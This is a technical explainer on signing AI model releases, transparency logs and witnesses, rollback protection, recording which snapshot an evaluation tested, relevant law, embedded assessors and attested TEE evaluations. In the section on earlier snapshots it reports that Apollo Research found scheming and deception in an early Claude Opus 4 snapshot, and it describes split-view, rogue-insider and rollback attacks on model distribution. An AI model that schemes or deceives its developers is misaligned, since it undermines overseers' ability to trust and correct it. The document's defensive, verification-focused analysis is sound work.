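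SLSA's remedy is a build system that isolates jobs from each other and from the signing credentials. SLSA acknowledges that this shifts trust to whoever runs the build system. Threshold signers can add another check by getting the digest from different sources. One could hash the chosen checkpoint in the training team's storage, another could take the digest from the evaluators, and a third could hash the packaged files on a machine that the release team doesn't administer. They would sign only if the digests agreed or someone could explain the difference, such as a file added in packaging. For ordinary software, SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild the program from source and compare results. Doing the same for a large model would mean training it again, so signers can check the copying and packaging by comparing digests, but not the training.

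### How outsiders check a log's history

Rekor's public record is a transparency log. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root digest together with the number of entries. Anyone can then ask for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The user combines the entry's digest with the other digests in the proof and checks that the result matches the signed root, the same way they would check one file against a model's Merkle root. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, few enough to store beside the model's signature.

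A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. The operator supplies one digest that covers entries 5 to 8, and the user hashes it together with yesterday's root. If the first four entries are unchanged, the result equals today's root. If the operator has edited or deleted entry 2, no digest will produce today's root unless the operator can break the hash function. Other log sizes need a few more digests.

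A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs. The operator shows customers a log that lists a tampered model, so their software accepts the signature, and shows the developer one without that entry. Each log grows consistently and passes every test, so neither side notices this split view. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable. It is permanent because no consistency proof can rejoin the two histories, but it is easy to detect only if the customers and the developer compare roots.

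Witnesses make that comparison for them. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest root it has seen from each log and countersigns a new one only after checking the consistency proof. Recipients accept a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it. An honest witness that has signed one of the two histories will refuse to sign the other. Witnesses need few resources because they store only one root per log. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, they don't examine the entries, so they will countersign a log that lists a malicious model like any other.

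Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, built a small public log that accepts signatures from any two of three witnesses; his *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the full design. The log's operator needs only one colluding witness to show different users different histories, although Valsorda writes that this would take a quorum, which here means two. The colluding witness signs both histories, and each of the two honest witnesses signs the only one it has seen, so both histories have the required two signatures. Valsorda's own company runs both the log and one of the witnesses, so anyone monitoring the log should ask for all three signatures. If users instead accept any 3 of 10 witnesses, Valsorda says that monitors need signatures from at least 8, because only then must the two groups overlap.

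Google overstated the protection public logging offers when it announced the first stable version of the model-signing program, writing that logging "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible", so that every user gets the same model. In Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the developers promised to build witnessing into the new version "soon", and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* later described it as part of the design. But Sigstore has since decided to keep the older version as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Independent witnesses are also scarce: Transparency.dev counts 15 dedicated witness devices around the world, all run under the reputation of a single team. Even with a perfectly witnessed log, a developer could sign and log two models and send each to different customers, and both would have valid entries.

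### Whether logging stops a rogue insider

Sigstore's own announcement similarly claimed that logging helps people monitor signatures, and that this keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. But the log doesn't block such a release. An engineer who can start the company's release job could give it a modified checkpoint. The job would get its identity token, Fulcio would issue the certificate, and Rekor would record the signature. Customers would check everything and accept the model, partly because it has a log entry.

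The log leaves a record that the engineer can't erase, which may deter some people. But Trail of Bits, a security company that has been improving Sigstore's monitoring software, says in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that a log's strength is that people can look for unexpected entries, and that the benefits shrink greatly if nobody does.

Recipients also have to reject signatures that are missing from the log, because the model-signing program accepts ordinary long-lived keys too, and an insider who holds one can sign without creating a log entry. Certificates for websites and other internet services have a similar gap. Browsers generally require proof that a certificate is in a public log, but most programs that look up internet addresses don't, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*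 (2025).

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public lookup service run by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. The authority said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in public logs from the start. Cloudflare runs such a log and offers monitoring to others, but by its own account it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, after a stranger posted about them on a web forum. Its staff misjudged the first two reports they received. InfoQ (2026) reported that TanStack's maintainers also learned of their compromise from outside researchers rather than from their own alerts.

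Monitoring Rekor has been hard even for companies that want to do it. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to users to look for certificates issued in their name. NVIDIA wanted to detect signatures made under its AICR software's release identity that didn't come from a real release. It found that the old version of Rekor had no suitable search, so a monitor had to read every user's entries, and the log grew about 50 times faster than a monitor could read it. The new version can be read in bulk, roughly a hundred times faster, so one process can keep up. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) describes another option, a copy of the log that anyone can search as a database. In December 2025, a service that would email developers about new signatures in their name was still just a suggestion by Trail of Bits.

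A monitor also needs a list of approved digests to compare the entries with. Looking for unfamiliar identities would not have helped in the TanStack case, because the attacker used the right one. A model developer would need to keep the list outside the release pipeline and treat any other digest signed in its name as an emergency. It is better for someone outside the release team to run this check, because an insider who can edit the list or who receives the alerts can defeat it. SLSA also describes a simpler test, which is to raise an alarm when a release run fails but still publishes a package. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, so this alarm would have gone off within minutes.

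Even with good monitoring, a model can do harm before anyone responds. An insider who wants to pass off a model as the company's for only a day may not care about being discovered. To prevent an unauthorized release, the developer needs a restriction such as threshold signing, with signers who check the digest themselves.

### Withdrawing a model and blocking old versions

A developer that discovers a bad signature has to stop people from accepting it. The certificate's expiry doesn't help, because recipients only check that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to handling a hijacked account, recommends removing the hijacked identity from the recipient's list of permitted signers, replacing whatever that identity deployed, and searching the log for everything else it signed. If only one release is bad, the recipient can block that release's digest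 and keep the signer on the list.

Removing an identity also blocks the good models it signed, so someone else has to sign them again. The company can restore the identity after recovering the account, because the attacker has no lasting key. This procedure suits a company that controls the servers that check signatures. A developer whose model is on thousands of strangers' computers can only publish a warning and hope the owners change their verification rules.

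A transparency log doesn't stop an attacker from putting back an old, properly signed model, because, as Valsorda notes of his own log, an inclusion proof shows that an entry exists and not that it is the latest. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates safely, deals with the problem by dividing the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Usual place for the keys |
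|---|---|---|
| root | the keys for each role and how many signatures each needs | offline, with several people |
| targets | the approved files and their digests | offline |
| snapshot | the current version number of the targets list | online or offline |
| timestamp | which snapshot is current, with a short expiry | online, signing automatically |

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in version 7 of a model and replaces it with version 8. Three of five release managers sign a new targets list that contains only version 8. The snapshot role signs the new list's version number, and an automated service signs a timestamp that lasts 24 hours. A server about to load the model fetches the timestamp first and checks that it hasn't expired. It then fetches the snapshot named in the timestamp, then the targets list, and compares the model's digest with the one in the list.

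An attacker who controls the download site but has no keys can keep sending the old files and the old lists. This works for at most a day, after which the timestamp expires and the server reports an error. If the attacker also steals the timestamp key, they can keep signing fresh timestamps for the old snapshot. Servers that have already received the new snapshot will reject the old one's lower version number, but the rest will stay on version 7. The attacker still can't get a modified model accepted, because that also requires the targets signatures. Dividing the roles also means the release managers don't have to meet every day to confirm that nothing has changed.

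If an attacker steals one of these keys, the holders of the root keys can sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key. Sigstore uses TUF this way to distribute and revoke its own keys, and can mark a key as compromised from a certain date so that earlier signatures remain valid. Sigstore's use of TUF doesn't protect the models that people sign with Sigstore. For that, the models' publishers would have to maintain their own targets list or an equivalent.

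A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can hold a server on an old version, but it also means that an outage of the timestamp service stops servers from loading anything new. NVIDIA describes a harmless case of the same delay in its signing program. If the program's saved settings go out of date, it can revert to the old version of Rekor until the TUF timestamp expires and the program fetches new settings.

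### Logs for unreleased models

A developer may not want to record unreleased models in a public log. The digest doesn't reveal anything about the weights, but the entry also shows when the developer signed and under which identity, which may include the name of a project or job. A competitor could count the signatures and guess when a launch was near. Names are hard to hide by hashing, because an outsider can hash every likely name and look for a match. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses and solved it with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check.

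The developer can also run a private log. Sigstore's software allows this, and NVIDIA lets users of its signing program choose their own log instead of the public one. But outsiders want to check the developer, and a developer that runs the log could show its auditors one history and its servers another, or rebuild the whole log after an incident.

Outside witnesses could prevent much of this without learning what the developer is working on, since they need only the root digests and consistency proofs. A developer could ask a few independent organisations to countersign its private log every day. When it released a model, it would publish the model's log entry with an inclusion proof, and anyone could confirm that the entry had been in the log since, say, the week of the evaluation. The developer couldn't backdate the entry unless enough witnesses helped.

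The witnesses still wouldn't know whether an entry was legitimate. Someone would have to read the entries to check, perhaps an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement. The signed root would also reveal how many entries the log held, though the developer could hide the pace of its work by adding dummy entries on a fixed schedule.

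## Recording which model an evaluation tested

A transparency log can prove that a developer signed a certain digest in the week of an evaluation, but not that the testers used the model with that digest. Only the testers can record that. Published results usually give just the model's name, sometimes with a date or a word like "preview". Several times since late 2024, results published under a model's name have come from a different model than the one the public received.

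### Llama 4, o3 and earlier snapshots

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta had customized that version to suit human preferences and submitted it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different model from the one people could download.

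heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena allowed customized models and that Meta had labelled this one correctly. But Meta didn't say that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. LMArena replied, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta "should have made it clearer" what it had submitted. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its policy and tested the downloadable version, which came out behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

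The preview and released versions of OpenAI's o3 scored differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. ARC Prize tested the preview in December 2024, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

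OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released model accepted images, had less computing available for each question, and had extra training for chat products. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in score came from the weights and how much from the reduced computing.

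Developers disclose similar gaps in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for o1, copied in *Scope of testing*, lists two tested checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI warned that "exact performance numbers for the model used in production may vary slightly", but judged that its earlier tests still applied because the later training made only small improvements, such as better formatting.

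For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic tested many snapshots (checkpoints), including some without safety training, and pooled their scores to decide which safeguards the model needed. The published results came from "the final, deployed model unless otherwise specified". One exception was a sabotage test run by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's statement that Apollo assessed "an early snapshot". Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that snapshot. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* finds it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final model. If the commenter is right, Apollo's findings cover only the early snapshot.

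Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview again attributes all results to the final snapshot "unless otherwise stated", and some of its alignment findings come from earlier snapshots. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators tested "different iterations of the model".

Testing early snapshots is good practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late to catch risks from models a company already uses internally. But testing more snapshots makes it easier to attach a result to the wrong one. An outside index, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), notes where the final rounds of safety tests used the released version. For a closed model, though, the only evidence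 of this is normally the developer's own statement.

### What a record should contain

A usable record identifies everything that could change the result. It starts with the root digest of the artifact and separate digests for the weights, tokenizer and chat template, so a reader can see which part differs if the root doesn't match. It should also list any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that an operator adds when loading the model. Adapters are often stored in a different directory, so the model's root digest may not cover them. If there are none, the evaluator should write "none", because a blank might mean nobody checked.

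Two systems with identical weights can behave differently. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the two could give very different results even though their weight digests would match. OpenAI says in one of its system cards that it runs a set of safety evaluations "without system-level safeguards" to see how the model itself behaves. That is a sensible test, but its result describes a different setup from the one users get, so the record has to show which safeguards were on.

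Some safeguards pass questions to a second model. During outside testing, Claude Fable 5 flagged some science questions as dangerous and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response. The testers had to score tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those that involved both models. An evaluator who missed the log event would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

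The record also needs the system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the prompt on its Claude website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. An operator who wants to keep the prompt secret can record a digest of it instead, adding a long random number to the text before hashing it so that nobody can find a short prompt by hashing guesses.

Sampling settings control how the model produces answers, and include the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the reasoning effort, the limit on length and the number of attempts. In ARC Prize's tests, changing only the reasoning effort raised the released o3's score from 41% to 53%. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking making several attempts in parallel. Its GPT-5 system card used the gpt-5-thinking results as a proxy. A record that listed the number of attempts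 would make such a substitution visible.

Recording counts is better than recording percentages. The released o3 answered only 93 of 100 puzzles at the medium setting, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, which gave a score of 53%. Counting only the puzzles it answered would have given 57%.

Test code and datasets also change, so they need digests too. A digest can record exactly which questions a private test used without revealing them. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private puzzles. Any models used for comparison also need digests. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI takes the scores of earlier models from "the latest versions of those models", so a later card could give a different score for the same model name.

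Finally, the record gives the dates and the evaluator's identity, and the evaluator signs it. Here is an example, with invented digests and an invented claim type:

```
document type:  in-toto statement, version 1
subject:        example-model, candidate 3     root 8f2c...
claim type:     safety evaluation, version 1
claim:
  digests:        computed by the evaluator; whole files, SHA-256
  weights:        47ad...  d013...
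  tokenizer:      c07a...
  chat template:  19be...
  adapters:       none
  system prompt:  6e50...
  safeguards:     off; no fallback model
  server code:    a9f1...
  sampling:       temperature 1.0; 32,000 tokens; 5 attempts per task
  test code:      b77d...
  dataset:        2c48...  (200 tasks, private)
  result:         1,000 attempts; 992 completed; 31 gave harmful help
  dates:          9 to 11 November 2026
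  evaluator:      Example Evaluations
signature:      by Example Evaluations, over everything above
```

The line saying who computed the digests is easy to forget, but without it readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator computed them or copied them from the developer. An evaluator who had the model files could hash them, while one who tested the model over the internet can only copy the digest the developer supplied.

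If the developer then releases an artifact with the root digest 8f2c, the result applies to it, with the caveat that the safeguards were off during the test. If the released root is different, the reader can compare the separate digests to see what changed. A new chat template might justify repeating part of the test, while new weights mean that the evaluator tested a different model.

An evaluation score can't replace a model's digest as a record of which model was tested. On a test of 100 puzzles, a score of 53% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish two neighbouring checkpoints that differed by one or two points.

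### Integrity, provenance and property claims

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds, all ending with the words "as attested by identity A". They can be combined to describe a case like that of Claude Opus 4, in which an outside group tested an early snapshot:

| Kind | What it states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| integrity | model X has this digest | the developer signs that the released model has root 8f2c |
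| provenance | process P produced model X from inputs I | the developer signs that it trained snapshot 51e0 further to produce 8f2c |
| property | model X has property P | the evaluator signs that snapshot 51e0 deceived users in 12% of tests |

A reader with all three claims knows that the bad result belongs to a predecessor of the released model, but not whether the released model still deceives people, because the further training could have made it better or worse. A property claim therefore applies only to the model whose digest it contains. If a developer believes an old result still holds, as OpenAI did with o1, it is making a new property claim about the released model. It should sign that claim itself and give its reasons, so that readers don't take the evaluator's signature on the old result as agreement.

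The Coalition expects users to trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This works well when somebody can find the error, but outsiders can't repeat the test on the exact artifact of a closed model, so a false property claim might go undetected for years.

The Coalition also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. This is surely wrong, because a signed record showing that a developer tested one snapshot and released another would be useful evidence against the developer.

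### Attaching the result to the model

The Coalition says that developers could add further information, such as a model card, to the in-toto statement that the OMS format already uses. Other existing formats could carry an evaluation result too:

| Format | Where the result would go | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto test result | a claim about the model, listing tests that passed, failed or gave a warning | has no natural place for a score |
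| SLSA provenance | a claim about the results file, with the model and the test code listed as inputs | a search by the model's digest has to look through the inputs |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | the performance section of a model card | the developer usually writes it |
| SPDX bill of materials | the fields for metrics and safety risk in its AI profile | the developer usually writes it |

SLSA provenance is meant to record how a build system produced a program. An evaluation similarly takes in a model, test code and a dataset and produces a file of results, so the same fields fit quite well. The system that ran the test signs the provenance, which helps show that nobody typed in the score by hand.

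A bill of materials lists the components in a product. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its datasets and some facts about its performance, and can give a digest for each component. It is a good place for a buyer to learn that an evaluation exists, and it can link to the evaluator's separate signed claim.

Most developers keep some kind of internal model registry, a database that lists each model's versions, where the files are and often its test scores. MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, also lets a team give a version an alias such as "champion" and later move the alias to a newer version. Engineers can then write programs that always load the current champion, but the alias is a poor way to identify an evaluated model because it may refer to different weights a week later.

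An administrator can usually edit the registry as well. Suppose the evaluators tested the model with root 51e0 and the administrator changes the entry to 8f2c. The test scores then appear beside the wrong model, and someone who looks only at the registry won't notice. The administrator could also leave the entry alone and replace the files it points to. If the registry stores digests, anyone who hashes the files again can detect that they were replaced, but this check won't reveal an edited entry, because the administrator has changed the digest itself.

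With a signed claim, the administrator could not change 51e0 to 8f2c without invalidating the evaluator's signature. They could still delete the claim, so the evaluator should keep a copy and enter it in a transparency log. A developer can keep using its existing registry to find models and require a signed claim, checked against the actual files, before releasing a model.

### What the law requires

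No rule in the European Union, California or New York appears to require a developer to identify the tested version of a closed model by digest. The EU comes closest with its general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On the code's documentation form, developers provide evidence of a model's authenticity, where available, such as a secure hash if they distribute the files or a web address if they offer the model as a service. A web address doesn't identify an artifact any better than a model's name does.

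The code also has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers that sign up to it send regulators a report describing the versions they offer and how the risks of those versions differ, and they keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for ten years. A regulator could reasonably ask for a digest in these records, but a developer could meet the written requirements with version names alone.

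California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't prescribe how to identify the model that was assessed. The developer's safety framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, which could include the swaps that signing is meant to detect.

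California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that knowingly published one model's results under another's name could violate this rule. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mix-up between two snapshots probably wouldn't be a violation. Signed evaluation records would make it much easier for a court to tell deliberate mislabeling from an honest mistake.

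New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. A third party can't repeat a test without knowing which model to run it on, so regulators might have read this as a duty to identify the artifact. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's law.

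Developers' current disclosures reflect these rules. According to Anthropic's September card, the company's compliance framework covers both the California act and the EU code, and the company brings in outside evaluators under the same framework. The card's only description of the tested version is that it was the final snapshot unless otherwise specified.

### What embedded assessors can check

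Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API, which lets them send questions to the developer's servers but doesn't let them hash the weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It also relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

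METR's statement in the system card gives the model's name in square brackets, "[Mythos 5.1]". Editors normally use brackets to mark words they have inserted, so METR may have known the model by a different name. If so, readers have to trust Anthropic that both names refer to the same model. If METR's statement and the release announcement had each included a digest of the model, readers could have compared the digests.

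For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Internal models are harder to identify because they may never get a public name. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report called two internal models Model 1 and Model 2, and Anthropic stated in its September card that neither is Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had published digests of all three, readers could at least have confirmed that the files were different.

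Several organisations gained closer access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), an article for a Japanese news site, reports that the six people from METR can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They have company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

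OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will have "scoped" access for four months to examine models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

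It is unclear whether any of these assessors can confirm which weights they are testing. METR's team at Anthropic seems best placed. They can probably look up a model in the company's internal systems, but that would show them only the registry entry. To confirm the weights, they would need permission to read the files or to run a hashing program where the files are stored. Developers guard their weights against theft, so even employee-like access may not include that permission. OpenAI lists "employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols, but this probably refers to statements by staff, not to signed digests.

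Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI ran itself, so it needs to find out which snapshot produced each result. If OpenAI didn't record digests at the time, Transluce would have to work this out from logs and file names.

Confidentiality need not prevent an evaluation report from including the model's digest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A developer would have little reason to redact a digest, because competitors could not use it to build a better model. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so it could tell readers whether it had confirmed the weights even if the digest stayed private.

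An agreement could have an assessor run their own copy of the hashing program on each tested model's stored files, with an employee present, and put the digest in the signed evaluation record. This takes minutes, and the weights can stay in the building. The assessor would still need evidence that the server answering the test questions had loaded those files, which is easier to get if the evaluation runs inside a TEE.

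## Running the evaluation inside attested hardware

A signed evaluation record is only as reliable as the evaluator who signed it. When the evaluation runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), software there hashes the model, runs the test, and has the chip sign the hash and the score together. Readers then rely on the chip maker and that software, and much less on the evaluator or the developer.

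A TEE also makes it easier to run a test when the developer won't hand over its weights and the evaluator won't hand over its questions. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking meant to keep test questions out of training data, compares several arrangements. In one, both sides give their secrets to a third party, who can read everything. In another, each side encrypts its secret so that only a TEE can decrypt it, and even the company running the machine can't read either. Later designs also keep a lasting record of which weights received which score.

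### From encrypted weights to a signed score

The fullest design for safety tests comes from the University of Cambridge. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an audit with a developer, who owns the model, and an auditor, who has agreed the test with a regulator. It runs as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a key pair. The chip signs a hardware attestation that covers the image and the public key.
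2. The developer checks that the attestation names an approved image, then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it.
3. The auditor makes the same check and sends the test program and the questions, also encrypted.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the tested code can't interfere with the rest of the TEE. The test program produces one overall score.
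5. The TEE hashes the model and the test, and the chip signs a hardware attestation that links the digests to the score.
6. The TEE publishes the score and the attestation in a transparency log and shuts down.

Because the only output is one score, a malicious test program can leak little of the weights. The developer also gains nothing by submitting a better-behaved model than the one it plans to sell, because the log would list the good score under a digest that doesn't match the served model.

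The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It passes only the two digests to the attestation function and publishes the score separately. In a literal implementation, someone who controlled the publication step could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. The pseudocode also hashes the model and the test after the run, so any code that escaped the sandbox could alter them before they were hashed. Putting the score in the signed data and hashing the inputs on arrival would easily fix both problems.

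Users can check that later answers come from the audited model. A second TEE fetches the audit's attestation from the log, and the developer loads the model into it. The TEE hashes the model and shuts down if the digest differs from the audited one. A user sends an encrypted question and gets the answer with a new hardware attestation, which covers the model's digest, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

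Connecting a safety evaluation to an answer requires four claims. The audit supports the first, that testers evaluated this digest, and the later step supports the claims about loading and answering. The remaining claim is approval, which someone at the developer still has to sign.

The later step could also help outside assessors who can reach a model only through the developer's servers. If every answer came with such an attestation, the assessors could confirm that the same weights produced all the answers they received.

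### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (attempts to get toxic replies), with 500 prompts from each. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

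| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the paper's prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's summary puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure compares four ordinary cores without an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12).

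Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens a second. The enclave also doubled the hourly price, because Amazon's design reserves part of the machine for the host, so getting four cores for the enclave required renting eight.

These speeds are adequate for multiple-choice questions, where an answer takes about five tokens, but not for modern safety tests. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts of 32,000 tokens each would take one such enclave 201 days and cost about $1,860. At the GPU's speed and price, the same evaluation would take 44 hours and cost about $38. An evaluator could finish sooner by dividing the work among many enclaves, but would still pay the higher price.

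*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that CPUs with AMX, a set of built-in instructions for matrix arithmetic, can be more cost-efficient in confidential mode than NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

The ordinary processors scored about as low on MMLU with the same compressed model, so the enclave doesn't explain the lower score. The three CPU scores differ by up to 4 points because the model picks its words partly at random. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so differences of this size are not unusual. An attested score is therefore evidence of one run's result, and a second run of the same weights could score slightly higher or lower.

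Amazon makes the hardware, runs the machines and signs the attestations, so anyone relying on the prototype has to trust one company for all three. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can pick one they trust. But each TEE would then hold the developer's weights and the auditor's questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to leak both.

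### Later versions on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the chip, might cut the overhead to a factor of five. Later systems had much lower overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) ran attested evaluations on an Intel processor with a TEE and an H100. Llama-3.1-8B, this time uncompressed, finished MMLU in 7.93 minutes, compared with 7.73 minutes on the same protected machine without the extra hashing and signing. Across the three models tested, the hashing and signing took between 0.9% and 2.5% of the total time.

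Those figures apply when the test questions fit in the TEE's protected memory. A larger dataset has to stay on disk, where the machine's operator could give the TEE one set of questions for hashing and another for the test. To prevent this, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each question, together with its position in the dataset, as the program reads it. They convert each hash to a large number and multiply the numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the program can read the questions in random order and still get the same expected value. If the operator changes a question or swaps two, the product changes. The method takes about 2.3 milliseconds per question and raised the overhead on MMLU to between 7.7% and 11.2%.

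The comparison leaves out the slowdown from the protected machine itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured this separately and found that a server handling many requests at once had 11.5% to 20.2% lower throughput in confidential mode. Together, the two results suggest that an attested evaluation on an H100 takes very roughly 15% to 30% longer than an ordinary one. A developer could easily accept that delay for a safety test before release.

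Model size is a bigger obstacle. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the weights fit on one GPU, and their GPU had 94 GB of memory. Kimi K2, at 554 GB, would need at least six of those GPUs to hold its weights. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right software and settings, confidential inference on these chips runs almost as fast as ordinary inference. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid running an attested safety evaluation of a frontier model, though nobody seems to have published one.

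The signed data in the GPU system cover the model, the tokenizer, the test set, the score and the state of the GPU, but don't list the system prompt or the sampling settings separately. An evaluator who wants to record them has to build them into the test software, which the TEE also measures, or add them to the signed data.

Attesting each answer separately takes longer than attesting a whole test at once. Hashing the 15 GB of Llama weights took about 27 seconds, which tripled the time for a single answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. A 50-question session with one round of hashing took 256 seconds, up from 227.

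*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), a system from Nokia Bell Labs, produces certificates that anyone, including an auditor or customer, can verify without contacting the machine, even long after the TEE has shut down. It uses a small TEE as a controller that creates a signing key when it starts. The chip's attestation includes the matching public key, and the controller signs a certificate containing digests of the test program, its inputs and its outputs. In one example, running GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on a tiny model with 135 million parameters took 65 minutes and produced a 25 KB certificate. The code is public, so an evaluator could try it today on Microsoft's cloud.

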